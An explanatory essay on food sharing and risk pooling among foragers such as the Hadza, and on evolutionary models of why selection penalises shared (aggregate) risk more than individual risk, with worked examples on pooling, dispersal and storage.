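# Food sharing and risk pooling among foragers, and the attitudes to risk that selection favours

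## Individual and shared risk in a foraging camp

Foragers live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food. They seldom eat only what they obtain themselves. Gurven and Jaeggi (2015), in *Food Sharing*, call food sharing a human universal and place it at the centre of forager social life. Many foragers also maintain ties with friends and relatives in other camps whom they can visit in hard times, and some store food. Anthropologists study these habits as forms of insurance because they change who goes hungry when something goes wrong. The simplest is pooling, in which several producers put their food together and divide it. These habits also interest economists and biologists, because evolutionary theory predicts that natural selection shapes how willing people are to take risks, and that the effect depends greatly on whether bad luck strikes people one at a time or all at once.

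The Hadza, about a thousand people who live near Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania, face the problem in an extreme form. *Hadza Men's Follows, 1985–1986* (O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones, 2024) describes camps south of the lake where O'Connell and Hawkes lived in the mid-1980s. A camp in the late dry season usually held 50 to 60 people, most of them in eight or nine families. The men hunted large animals with bows, from blinds beside waterholes or on long walks, and on most days none of them got one. Over 188 days the residents took 56 large carcasses, some by driving lions or leopards off a kill. The carcasses held about 4,200 kg of edible meat, an average of 75 kg each.

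On a good day, one of seven hunters kills an antelope with 75 kg of meat on it and the other six come back with nothing. If he kept the meat for a household of five, each person would have to eat 15 kg before it spoiled. In practice, the whole camp ate from such a carcass, and adults from other camps came for their share within a day.

### Whose luck it is

Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker (1999), in *Risk-sensitive adaptive tactics*, define risk as unpredictable variation in the outcome of a behaviour, where the outcome matters for survival and reproduction or for well-being. They distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of harm such as too little food, and from uncertainty, which is ignorance of the odds. A Hadza man may know from long experience that about one hunting trip in 25 ends with a large animal, but he still cannot predict whether today's trip will.

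A risk is idiosyncratic if its outcomes are independent across the members of a stated population. If the seven hunters face idiosyncratic risk, knowing that six failed does not help predict whether the seventh will. A risk is aggregate if all the members share the same outcome. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare idiosyncratic risk to each person flipping his own coin, and aggregate risk to a single coin flip that decides for everybody. Each person's odds can be the same in both cases, so a hunter would have to compare his record with other people's to tell which risk he faced.

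Whether a risk is idiosyncratic or aggregate depends on the population being considered. Suppose that the waterhole beside one camp dries up and the game leaves. For the 55 or so people in that camp, the risk is aggregate, since they all lose the same hunting ground on the same day. The 200 to 300 Hadza who lived in the region, however, were usually spread over six to ten camps. If the camps depend on different waterholes, and these fail at different times, the same event is idiosyncratic among camps, though still common to the people inside each one. It is useful to call this a camp-wide shock. A drought that dries out every waterhole in the region is aggregate for all the camps there, but it might still be idiosyncratic among regions that are far enough apart.

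Most real risks fall somewhere between the two coins. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) measure this position with a number from 0 to 1, the grain of the environment, in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*. In their simulations, conditions are good or bad overall with equal probability, and each individual then meets the overall condition with probability 0.5 + grain/2. Individuals' conditions are independent at grain 0 and identical at grain 1. At grain 0.5, three in four individuals on average meet the overall condition.

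Hadza hunting also seems to lie between the extremes. For 43 days in a row, from 28 May to 10 July 1986, none of the eight to ten active hunters in the observed camps obtained a large animal. If carcasses had arrived independently at the average rate of 56 in 188 days, the chance of getting none in a given 43-day stretch would be about three in a million. One very productive season supplied 31 of the 56, but even at the rate for the remaining days the chance is only about one in 2,000. Something was therefore affecting all the hunters together. The season is an obvious candidate, since hunters did best late in the dry season, when game had to gather at the few remaining waterholes. The men were also busy collecting honey in late May and early June, so part of the gap may reflect what they went out to look for.

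### What people catch and what they eat

Production risk is variation in how much food a person acquires, and consumption risk is variation in how much that person eats after sharing. On the good day described above, one man acquired 75 kg of meat and the other six acquired nothing. If the camp divided the meat evenly among 55 people, each person ate a little under 1.4 kg. Sharing reduced consumption risk without changing production risk, and would have done so whatever the hunter's motive for giving up the meat.

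How much food sharing reduces consumption risk depends on whether people fail independently. Gurven and Jaeggi give the example of six foragers who each fail on 60% of days and pool what they catch. If their failures are independent, the probability that all six fail on the same day is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. But if all six depend on one herd, they all fail when it moves away, so they go without on 60% of days, as they would alone.

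Even when hunters succeed or fail independently, the whole camp can go without large game on a given day. At the Hadza success rate of about 4% per trip that Gurven and Jaeggi report, eight hunters who go out separately have a 72% chance of bringing home none between them. On such days the camp ate mostly plant food, much of which women gathered. A record of meat alone therefore overstates how much a person's total diet varied.

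### From food to offspring

The fitness function, which gives the expected number of surviving offspring for each amount of food eaten, explains why variation in diet matters even when the average is adequate. Robson and Robalino write it as *f*(*r*), where *r* stands for resources. They show that in a large population facing idiosyncratic risk, the type with the highest average value of *f*(*r*) does best, because individuals' good and bad luck cancels out.

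The function is concave where each extra unit of food adds less than the one before. In an invented example, a year on one unit of food a day adds 0.10 surviving offspring on average, a year on two units adds 0.16, and a year on three adds 0.19. Someone who can count on two units gets 0.16, while someone with an even chance of a one-unit year or a three-unit year gets the average of 0.10 and 0.19, which is 0.145. Both eat two units on average, but the second person does worse because dropping from two units to one loses 0.06, while rising from two to three adds only 0.03. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average value of a concave function is lower than its value at the average input.

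The curve is probably concave only in its upper part. Winterhalder and colleagues expect an S shape, in which extra food brings accelerating benefits to someone close to starvation and diminishing benefits to someone who already has plenty. They cite an experiment by Caraco and colleagues (1980) that found this shape in yellow-eyed juncos, a small North American songbird. On the lower, convex part, a gamble is better than a steady ration with the same average. If the steady ration is too small to live on, the gamble at least offers some chance of survival. Winterhalder and colleagues presume that animals spend most of their time on the upper part, where steady food is better. This assumption is plausible for foragers who are getting by, but much less safe in a famine.

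The shape also depends on how long a person must live with the outcome. Winterhalder and colleagues give the example of a large mammal without water, whose condition after six hours is very different from its condition after six days or six weeks. Similarly, a day without meat does a forager little harm if there are roots and berries in camp, but a month without enough food of any kind does much more.

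More of one food does not necessarily make people better off. In the late dry season of 1985, the camp obtained more than 1 kg of meat per resident per day, the highest seasonal return in the anthropologists' five years of fieldwork, but the children lost weight on average. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that too much protein may have been responsible.

### Two ways of averaging

When the fitness function is concave, variable food lowers a person's expected number of offspring. Variation in offspring numbers can also do harm from one generation to the next, even when the function is a straight line. In a model by Haaland and colleagues, the variable strategy yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, and the safe strategy always yields 1.8. We can treat these yields as offspring per parent and, for simplicity, assume that each child has one parent.

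The variable strategy multiplies its numbers by 0.2 in a bad generation and 3.8 in a good one, so its arithmetic mean is 2.0, higher than the safe strategy's 1.8. But growth compounds across generations. If everyone who follows the variable strategy meets the same conditions, a bad generation followed by a good one turns 100 individuals into 20 and then 76, while the safe strategy turns 100 into 180 and then 324. The geometric mean accounts for this compounding. For two numbers it is the square root of their product, here the square root of 0.76, or about 0.87. A population that multiplied by 0.87 in each generation would reach the same size after two generations, so the variable type is shrinking despite its higher arithmetic mean.

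If each follower of the variable strategy instead tosses a separate coin, about half get 0.2 and half get 3.8 in every generation of a large population, and the type grows from 100 to 200 to 400, ahead of the safe one. It does better even though the odds for each individual have not changed, which is the core of the prediction that selection penalises aggregate risk more than idiosyncratic risk.

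The effect is weaker when individuals gamble repeatedly within a lifetime. When Haaland and colleagues let individuals add up the payoffs of several gambles before breeding, the two strategies do about equally well at five gambles, even when everybody shares the same conditions. A hunter's luck varies daily over thousands of days, so good days can make up for bad ones if he survives the bad ones, but a severe drought may come only once or twice in his lifetime.

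### Hazards by duration and reach

It therefore helps to sort the hazards of foraging by how long they last as well as by how many people they strike together.

| Hazard | Typical duration | Who suffers together | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily hunting luck | Days | One hunter and his dependants | Sharing within the camp |
| Illness or injury | Weeks or longer | One household | Food and childcare from other households |
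| A poor season near one camp | Months | The whole camp | Moving, partners in other camps, stored food |
| Regional drought | A season to several years | Every camp in the region | Partners outside the region, or large enough stores |

*Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* (Page, Migliano and colleagues, 2023) discusses two hazards for mobile foragers: daily variation in food returns, and longer shortfalls when illness, accident or disability stops someone working. Pooling can help with both, provided the households involved do not suffer at the same time. A neighbour can also help by looking after children, which frees a mother to forage even on a day when nobody has food to spare. Gurven and Jaeggi raise the possibility that some generous hunters share food as insurance, and benefit only if they fall sick or are hurt.

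For the larger hazards, sharing within the camp can divide a shortage more evenly but cannot add food. Extra food has to come from another place or time. Partners in other camps can supply it if their own camps are doing well. A household can also draw on food it has stored, which Page and colleagues call retaining risk because the household absorbs the loss out of its own surplus. Storage can work even when every neighbour is also short of food, if the store is big enough.

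The table's categories are less distinct in practice. An infectious disease can incapacitate a whole camp, and when game leaves the area, all the hunters may do badly at once. A yearly dry season is a hazard but hardly a risk in Winterhalder and colleagues' sense, because people know it is coming and only its severity is unpredictable. Some shocks are larger than any in the table. Robson and Robalino cite a genetic study which inferred that, somewhat less than a million years ago, only about one in a hundred of our ancestors survived some event. If that is right, no arrangement among neighbouring camps would have given much protection.

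### How far recent foragers can guide

Recent foragers differ too much for any one group to represent the rest. Hunters in the American tropics succeed on 35 to 60% of trips, compared with 4% for the Hadza. The Ache of Paraguay share the same kinds of game differently on foraging treks than in their permanent settlement. The Agta of the Philippines, whom Page and colleagues studied, combine fishing, hunting and gathering with some farming, trade and wage labour, and some households keep rice.

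Wood and Marlowe, who used observations of the Hadza from 2006 to 2013, reported that men brought small game and other foods home more often than the earlier team had seen twenty years before. *Hadza Men's Follows* offers two possible reasons. The number of outsiders in Hadza country had doubled while large animals declined, and the two teams collected their data differently.

Generalising from the Hadza to early humans is an even bigger step. O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones (2025) do so in *Targeting the Hunting Hypothesis*, reasoning that the Hadza live in an environment like the one in which the genus *Homo* evolved. They use the evidence to argue against the idea that early men hunted to feed their own families. This requires wild food to have been available in similar patterns then and now, which they assume for the sake of argument in their earlier article. Traded grain made up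 less than 5% of the Hadza diet in 1985, so these camps are about as good a case as a modern observer could hope for. But the Hadza also cooked in metal pots and traded honey with farming neighbours for maize and mead.

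## Why natural selection penalises shared risk more than individual risk

The strategy that yields 0.2 or 3.8 offspring is one case of a general result. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, credit the arithmetic to Lewontin and Cohen, who published it in 1969. Robson (1996), in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility*, used the result to work out which attitudes to risk natural selection should favour, and economists have argued over the answer since.

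### Two types, one lottery

Suppose that everyone lives for one generation and reproduces without a mate. A type is a set of people who share an inherited disposition, such as a taste for a certain kind of gamble. Each person in Types I and II faces a lottery with equal chances of having *f*₁ or *f*₂ offspring. Members of Type I draw separately, but everyone in Type II shares the outcome of a single draw.

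If Type I is large, individual luck cancels out and the type multiplies by (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 in every generation. Its long-run growth rate, which is the average logarithm of its growth factor per generation, is

ln[(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2].

Type II multiplies by *f*₁ in some generations and by *f*₂ in the rest. If *n* out of *T* generations bring *f*₁, the total growth factor is *f*₁ⁿ × *f*₂ᵀ⁻ⁿ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by *T* gives (*n*/*T*) ln *f*₁ + (1 − *n*/*T*) ln *f*₂. Over many generations *n*/*T* settles at one half, like the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses, so the long-run growth rate of Type II is

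(ln *f*₁ + ln *f*₂)/2.

The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality applies again and Type II grows more slowly whenever *f*₁ and *f*₂ differ. The gap between the two rates is the spreading gain, the extra long-run growth a type gets when its members face independent shocks instead of one common shock. Since the gap compounds, Type I eventually makes up almost the whole population. This happens even if nobody acts for the good of the group or knows which kind of risk they face.

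The gain is small for modest risks. If the lottery gives 10% more or 10% less than the average, the spreading gain is about 0.005 per generation, and Type I takes a hundred generations to grow by 65% relative to Type II. With outcomes of 0.2 and 3.8, the gain is 0.83, and Type I more than doubles relative to Type II in every generation. If *f*₂ is zero, the first bad draw wipes out Type II, while only half of Type I's members are childless in each generation.

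### The general criterion

Since most gambles contain both kinds of risk, suppose that the whole population is in one of several common states, such as drought or plenty, and that each person has independent luck within the state. The type that grows fastest is the one that maximises

Σ *p*ₛ ln E[offspring | *s*],

where *p*ₛ is the probability of state *s* and E[offspring | *s*] is the expected number of offspring in that state. The order of the steps matters. Averaging over individual luck comes first, without a logarithm, because that luck cancels out within a generation. The logarithm comes in only when averaging across common states, because these follow one another in time and their effects multiply. It is the same logarithm as in the Kelly rule for betting, under which a gambler who keeps reinvesting his winnings maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth. Sharing food and spreading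 people across places change different parts of this sum.

The criterion also applies to food. Suppose expected offspring equal the square root of the amount eaten, which makes the fitness function concave, and a person has an equal chance of eating 1 unit or 4 units, for an average of 2.5. If the risk is idiosyncratic, expected offspring are the average of 1 and 2, or 1.5, which a steady 2.25 units would also give. If the risk is aggregate, the average logarithm of expected offspring matters instead, and the equivalent steady ration is only 2 units. The drop from 2.5 to 2.25 comes from the concave fitness function, and the further drop to 2 comes from everyone sharing the same luck.

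*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) makes the same point using absolute risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly someone prefers a sure amount to a small gamble with the same average. If *u*(*c*) is the expected number of offspring from consumption *c*, absolute risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′ for idiosyncratic (individual) risk and −*u*″/*u*′ + *u*′/*u* for aggregate (shared) risk. The second is larger whenever more food means more offspring. If *u* were a straight line, selection would favour indifference to individual gambles but still favour caution about shared ones.

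### Does the penalty depend on counting in generations?

Human generations overlap, and births and deaths occur continuously. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, show that this can remove the penalty. In the simplest version of their argument, birth and death rates are the same for everyone at every age, and the whole population switches between growing at rate *r*₁ and growing at rate *r*₂, spending half its time in each state. Growth at rate *r* for time *t* multiplies a population by e^(*rt*), so the logarithm of its size rises by *r*₁ times the time spent in one state plus *r*₂ times the time spent in the other. The long-run growth rate is therefore (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2, the same as in a population whose members have independent luck.

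Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, give a numerical example in which nobody dies and the birth rate is 5% a year with probability 10%, and zero otherwise. Long-run growth is 0.5% a year whether people draw their birth rates separately or share a single draw. Shared risk carries no penalty here because babies can reproduce as soon as they are born. Those born early in a good spell have babies before it ends, and this extra compounding makes up for what the population loses in bad spells.

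Robson and Samuelson reply that the two results are compatible because they compare the gamble with different safe alternatives. A population that doubles in good years and halves in equally common bad years does not grow in the long run. Its two growth rates (the logarithms of its growth factors) average zero, so it does as well as a population that grows steadily at that average rate. But its two growth factors, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, and it does far worse than a population that multiplies by 1.25 every year. For foragers, the relevant comparison is therefore with what independent luck would have given them.

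Once people have to grow up before they can have children, the penalty returns even when one compares rates. Robson and Samuelson use the Euler–Lotka equation, which links a population's growth rate λ to births and survival at each age:

1 = ∫ e^(−λ*a*) *p*(*a*) μ(*a*) d*a*.

Here *p*(*a*) is the chance of surviving to age *a*, μ(*a*) is the birth rate at that age, and the factor e^(−λ*a*) gives later births less weight, since a child born into a larger population makes up a smaller share of it. If nobody dies, and fertility is zero until age *M* and constant at μ from then on, the equation reduces to μ = λe^(λ*M*). The growth rate λ then rises less than proportionally with fertility, because extra daughters have no children of their own until age *M*. So λ is a concave function of μ, and shared swings in fertility lower the average of λ.

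Suppose that women start having children at 15 and that fertility is 0.05 daughters a year in bad periods and 0.15 in equally common good ones, with each period lasting long enough for the population to settle down. The growth rates are about 3.1% and 6.1% a year, which average 4.6%. Steady fertility of 0.10 would give 4.8%, so the variation reduces growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. (A constant death rate would lower all these growth rates equally.) At that level of fertility, Robson and Samuelson calculate a relative risk aversion of 0.66 towards shared variation in fertility, where 0 means no penalty, as in the model without ages, and 1 corresponds to the logarithm in Robson's original criterion. A realistic delay before childbearing therefore restores a good part of the original effect.

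Shared risk can raise long-run growth as well as lower it, depending on the ages it affects. Robson and Samuelson find that small, rare shared shocks to fertility raise growth if they affect a single young age and lower it if they affect a single older age. Faster growth makes a population younger, so a rise in fertility at age 18 increases the proportion of people who are 18, and large rises add disproportionately to growth. A rise at age 40 reduces the proportion of people who are 40, so large rises add disproportionately little. In the simplest case, with constant birth and death rates, the effect of the shocks changes from positive to negative at the population's average age. They also find that shared variation in death rates does not lower growth if it affects every age equally, and raises growth if it affects only a narrow range of ages.

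These findings concern death rates that stay high or low for long periods, so they don't show that deadly droughts are exempt. For sudden disasters that kill part of the population at once, Robatto and Szentes also find that selection favours less tolerance of aggregate risk. In an example from Robson and Robalino, a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and only 3% of people survive it. It adds just under one percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death, but takes about 3.5 points off the population's long-run growth rate. A milder disaster with a 5% yearly chance, which kills half the population, reduces growth by about as much, although it adds 2.5 points to each person's risk. Sharing a risk therefore reduces growth most, relative to the risk each person faces, when the event is rare and very severe.

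The penalty can be much larger than in these examples. In *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds*, Robson and Samuelson (2022) study an extreme version of the S-shaped fitness function, in which people need a minimum amount of food to reproduce at all. They conclude that selection can then favour arbitrarily high aversion to aggregate risk.

Correlation between parents and children, unlike correlation between neighbours, can help a type grow, provided that risks are independent from one family to the next. Heller and Robson use the term "heritable risk" for cases where a child starts life with its parent's luck, for instance because it copies the parent's foraging technique. Lucky families then grow quickly for several generations and make up a growing share of the population. In Heller and Robson's example with a 5% birth rate, long-run growth rises from 0.5% a year towards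 5% as families keep their luck for longer.

Together, these models support a narrower claim than the one-generation model suggests. Selection should usually penalise aggregate risk more than individual risk, most clearly when the aggregate risk is of sudden mass death or of swings in the fertility of all adults. The size of this extra penalty depends on who is affected and for how long.

### What the penalty implies for preferences

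Expected utility, the standard theory of choice in economics, usually treats a person as caring only about the odds of her own outcomes. She would then be indifferent between flipping her own coin and having one flip decide the outcome for everyone. Under Robson's criterion she should prefer her own coin, so her preferences must depend on what happens to other people.

In Curry's (2001) model, which Robson and Robalino summarise, the type that comes to dominate maximises the expected ratio of a person's offspring to the average number in the rest of the population. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that other people average 3 children in good times and 1 in bad, and that you also have an equal chance of 3 or 1. If you do well exactly when they do, your ratio is always 1. If your luck is independent of theirs, the ratio averages 1.33. If you do well exactly when they do badly,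 it is 3 half the time and one third the other half, which averages 1.67. Your own odds are the same in all three cases, but three children are a larger share of the next generation when other people have few.

This is aversion to correlation rather than spite, because the other people's outcomes are the same in all three cases and only the timing changes. Heller and Nehama doubt that our ancestors could have followed such a rule, because it requires people to know what the rest of the population is doing. A forager could see how her neighbours were faring, but could hardly have tracked everyone who shared her inherited dispositions.

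Heller and Nehama's own solution requires no such knowledge, but it does require people to differ. In one of their examples, everyone can choose between a safe option that gives 1 offspring and a risky option that is equally likely to give 4 or 0.25. Everyone who takes the risk in a given generation gets the same result. The population stays the same size if everyone plays safe, and also stays the same size in the long run if everyone gambles, because it multiplies by 4 and by 0.25 equally often. But if half the people gamble in each generation, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, which gives a geometric mean of 1.25, or 25% growth per generation. No individual can get this result alone, since each must choose one option or the other.

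A population can reach the right split if its members differ in risk aversion. Heller and Nehama show that in the best mixture, the boldest people value a shared gamble at its arithmetic mean, which is 2.125 in the example. The most cautious value it at its harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, which is 0.47. Everyone else falls in between, so fewer people gamble as the safe option improves. The exact distribution is complicated, but their simulations show that an even spread of relative risk aversion from 0 to 2 does nearly as well. Everyone should still be neutral towards idiosyncratic risk in the number of their offspring.

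The result requires a single inherited type to produce both bold and cautious people, because the gain comes from restoring the split between them in every generation. If bold parents had only bold children and cautious parents only cautious ones, the two groups in the example would be separate lineages, each with a long-run growth rate of zero, and the 25% gain would vanish. The model also gives everyone the same choice between one safe option and one risky option. Heller and Nehama leave open what happens when there are several risky options, as there would be for a forager choosing among hunting grounds that fail at different times.

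### A laboratory test

Oprea and Robalino (2024) tested whether people today dislike sharing their luck with others. In their experiment, which Robson and Robalino describe, a subject stacks between 0 and 50 boxes, and a laser then fires at a random height in the same range. The subject earns a fixed sum for each box if the laser passes above the stack, and nothing if it hits. A taller stack therefore pays more if it is missed but is more likely to be hit. Someone who wanted only to maximise average earnings would stack 25 boxes, and a more cautious person would stack fewer.

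Each subject played one version alone, called ID for idiosyncratic, and one of three social versions:

- In LEAD, the subject's choice also set the stack height for 30 other subjects, and one laser fired at all 31 stacks.
- In POS, she chose only for herself, but saw the stacks that 30 others had chosen, and again all of them faced the same laser.
- In NEG, she also chose only for herself, but her stack hung from the ceiling, so a shot that spared the others was more likely to hit hers.

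For any given number of boxes, the subject's own odds were the same in every version. A subject who cared only about her own earnings would therefore stack the same number each time. A subject averse to correlation would stack fewer boxes in LEAD and POS than in ID, and more in NEG.

On average, subjects stacked 19.5 boxes when playing alone, and significantly fewer in both LEAD and POS. The LEAD result alone is ambiguous, since people may be more careful when they gamble with other people's money. That cannot explain the POS result, because the choice there affected nobody else. Imitation is also a less likely explanation, because subjects in NEG could see the other stacks too but did not become more cautious. They stacked slightly more boxes than in ID, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that people avoid positive correlation is therefore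 stronger than the evidence that they seek negative correlation.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Robson and Robalino use the utility function *x*^*r*, where *x* is money earned and a lower *r* means more caution. They give *r* as 0.738 in ID and report that it falls by 0.0118 in LEAD, a drop they compare to the difference in risk aversion between men and women. In this game the best choice for a given *r* is about 50*r*/(1 + *r*) boxes, so a fall of 0.0118 lowers it by about a fifth of a box. That seems very little for an effect comparable to a sex difference. A misplaced decimal point could explain it, since a fall of 0.118 would mean about two boxes fewer, but this is a guess.

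Even a sizeable effect would be weak evidence about evolution. The subjects were playing for money, and they may have learned to dislike shared losses during their own lives, because it is useful to have friends who are not in trouble at the same time. A concern with how one's earnings compare with other people's, whatever its origin, could also produce caution in POS. Oprea and Robalino prove that selection favours aversion to correlation in consumption if aggregate risk in offspring slows growth, but favours indifference or a liking for correlation if such risk is neutral or advantageous. Different population models lead to each of these three attitudes, so an experiment that finds aversion is consistent with some of the models but doesn't show that selection caused the aversion.

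Evidence on how attitudes to aggregate risk vary with age would be more telling. Robson and Samuelson's age-structured model implies that people should seek aggregate risk to their income when young and avoid it when older, which a general dislike of shared losses would not predict. They suggest this could be why people move out of the stock market in later life. Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, similarly use the evolved penalty to explain why people invest much less in shares than their attitudes to other risks would imply. But investors have other reasons for doing both. Older investors, for example, have fewer working years left to recover from a crash.

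Sharing a risk with 30 people makes almost no difference to the growth of a large population, so the theory does not directly predict any effect in groups this small. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may have evolved a rule of thumb that they apply to small groups as well. They put the typical hunter-gatherer group at around 30 people, which makes the idea more plausible, but a rule tuned to groups of that size would often be wrong. If a type's members live in many camps that fail independently, a shock that hits one camp slows the type's growth no more than individual bad luck does. Selection would favour wariness of sharing the camp's fate only if camps tended to fail together, or if most people of the same type lived in the same camp.

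## What sharing, spreading out and storing each do to risk

Sharing makes a hunter's diet steadier only to the extent that hunters fail independently of one another. How much it helps depends on how much of the catch they share, how many hunters there are and how closely their luck is correlated.

### What pooling does to the variance

Suppose that each of *n* people puts a fraction *t* of the catch into a pool, divides the pool equally with the others, and keeps the rest. Each catch has variance *v*, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and any two people's catches have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that their luck is unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always do well or badly together. The variance of what each person eats is then

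*v* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)((1 − *t*)² + (1 − (1 − *t*)²)/*n*)].

The terms come from splitting each person's luck into a part that everyone has in common, with variance *rv*, and a part that is his own, with variance (1 − *r*)*v*. Pooling does nothing to the common part, because everyone puts in the same windfall or shortfall and takes the same amount out. That is why *r* appears by itself in the formula, without *t* or *n*. A person's own luck still affects the food he keeps, which gives the term (1 − *t*)². The last term comes from the luck he gets back from the pool, his own included, averaged over the *n* people in the group.

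Take a catch that is equally likely to be 9 units of food or 1. The mean is 5 and the variance is 16. For a group of eight, and for a very large group that pools everything, the formula gives these variances in what a person eats:

| Correlation between catches | No pooling | Half the catch pooled | Whole catch pooled | Whole catch pooled, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
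| 0.25 | 16 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Pooling half the catch removes three quarters of the variance that full pooling would remove, so a group can get most of the benefit without sharing everything. Each added member reduces the variance by less than the one before, and the variance never falls below *rv*, however large the group. In the simulations by Haaland and colleagues, a grain of 0.5 produces a correlation of 0.25, so the middle row is not an extreme case.

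Pooling also makes the sharers' diets rise and fall together. If eight people's catches vary independently, their diets are uncorrelated when they share nothing. The correlation between any two diets is 0.27 when everyone pools half their catch, and 1 when they pool everything, because everyone then eats an equal share of the same pool.

Sharing removes the differences between how much campmates have to eat, but it doesn't change the group's total catch. The camp therefore has the same good and bad days as it would without sharing, and the group faces no new danger. The variance of the group's average catch is *v*[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*], which does not depend on *t*.

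### The smoothing gain

Variance in food matters to selection only through its effect on offspring. If expected offspring equal the square root of food eaten, a person who eats 9 units has 3 offspring on average, and a person who eats 1 unit has 1.

If people have independent luck and don't share, half of a large population has 3 offspring and half has 1, so the population multiplies by 2.000 each generation. If they pool everything in a large group, everyone eats 5 units and the growth factor is √5, or 2.236. The difference is the smoothing gain, the rise in expected offspring from evening out consumption when the fitness function is concave. If the whole population instead gets 9 units in good generations and 1 in bad ones, it multiplies by 3 or by 1, and its long-run growth factor is the geometric mean of the two, 1.732. Sharing within the group doesn't change this, because everyone always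 has the same amount.

Steady rations of 5, 4 and 3 units would produce the same three growth factors. Independent luck therefore costs the equivalent of one unit of food out of five, and shared luck costs two. (No real population doubles every generation for long, but an extra source of deaths that took the same share of every type would leave the ratios unchanged.)

Small groups get much of the gain from smoothing. If the population divides into many pairs with independent luck, and each pair pools its food, the growth factor is 2.118, halfway from 2.000 to 2.236. With groups of four, it is 2.183.

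Robson's criterion averages offspring within each common state of the world and then takes the logarithm. Sharing changes the average, before the logarithm is taken. If the number of offspring is a concave function of food over the whole range of outcomes, a given total of food yields the most offspring when everyone gets the same amount. Full sharing can therefore raise the number of offspring in a state where catches differ, and it never lowers the number in any state, so the correlation that sharing creates does not harm the sharers. A survival threshold breaks the concavity, and an equal division can then leave everyone with too little to survive.

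### The spreading gain

Now suppose the members of a type live in many regions. Everyone in a region still shares the same outcome, 9 units or 1, but the regions' outcomes are independent. In every generation about half the regions do well, so the type averages 2 offspring per person. If the next generation then spreads out evenly over all the regions, the type multiplies by 2.000 each generation instead of by an average of 1.732. This increase is the spreading gain. It occurs without any change in what people eat, and half of them still get 1 unit, as do all their neighbours.

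If the regions also exchange food until everyone has the same amount, each person eats 5 units, which adds the gain from smoothing and brings the growth factor to 2.236.

With only two regions, both do well a quarter of the time, both do badly a quarter of the time, and they differ half the time. Without food exchange, the type multiplies by 3 when both do well, by 1 when both do badly and by 2 when they differ, which gives a long-run factor of 1.861. With exchange, when the regions differ, everyone eats 5 units and has 2.236 offspring instead of an average of 2, which raises the long-run factor to 1.968.

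| Regions with independent outcomes | People spread out, food stays in its region | Food exchanged as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.732 | 1.732 |
| 2 | 1.861 | 1.968 |
| 4 | 1.933 | 2.119 |
| Very many | 2.000 | 2.236 |

The same figures apply to shocks that hit a whole camp, with camps in place of regions. The advantage depends on whether the places fail at different times. If two regions' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the advantage in long-run growth rate halves, and the factors fall to about 1.80 and 1.85.

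Spreading out once is not enough. If families then stay where they are, the many descendants of those in a lucky region all live there, and its next bad year hits them all. With a large number of such regions, the total population grows at close to the average rate for a while, because a few regions have long runs of luck. But each region's long-run growth factor is 1.732, and eventually the total grows no faster than that.

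Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, simulated this slowdown with independent lineages whose growth fluctuates around an average of 5% per unit of time. By the formula they fitted to the results, after about 18 units of time the average of ten lineages typically falls short of its expected value by an amount equal to its starting value. With a thousand lineages, this takes about 36 units, only twice as long. Movement between places therefore has an effect that adding more separate lineages alone can't produce.

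When food exchange is complete, everyone eats the same amount wherever they live, so no region's population outgrows another's and nobody has to move. The people of the two regions then do well or badly together, but the type still does better than it would if each region fared separately (1.968 against 1.861).

Ecologists call the movement of people or animals between places dispersal, and treat it as a form of bet-hedging, a strategy that accepts a lower average in return for less variation from one generation to the next. *Disadvantages of Preferential Dispersals in Fluctuating Environments* (2014) notes that random movement between two sites can keep a population going. Suppose each site multiplies its inhabitants by 3 or by 0.2 with equal chance. A population that stays at one site shrinks by about 23% per generation in the long run. A population that redivides itself evenly between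 two such sites each generation grows by about 11% per generation if the sites are independent.

The extra site need not be a good one. *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments* (2011) finds that dispersal can be advantageous even when it takes animals into sink patches, where a population would die out without newcomers. If the second site always multiplies its inhabitants by 0.9, a population that splits evenly between it and the variable site grows by about 4% per generation, although it would decline if it lived entirely in either. According to the same paper, correlated conditions across patches can disrupt this kind of bet-hedging.

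A type can also spread itself over activities. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) gives an example in which it rains in 20% of generations and everybody gets the same weather. One action brings 3 offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. A type that always bets on sunshine averages 2.4 offspring per individual, but the first rain wipes it out. A type does best when 80% of its members bet on sunshine and 20% on rain, which gives a long-run growth factor of about 1.82 per generation. If the weather varied independently between individuals, always betting on sunshine would be best.

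Zhang and colleagues conclude that when individuals' risks are highly correlated, selection will appear to act on them as a group, even if they never interact. Campmates who pool all their food correlate their risks in this way.

### Storage, and which practices convert risk

Storage averages food supply over time rather than over people, as sharing does, so it reduces risk less the more alike successive years are. A store helps little if several bad years come in a row and the food runs out before they end. Spoilage and theft reduce the benefit further.

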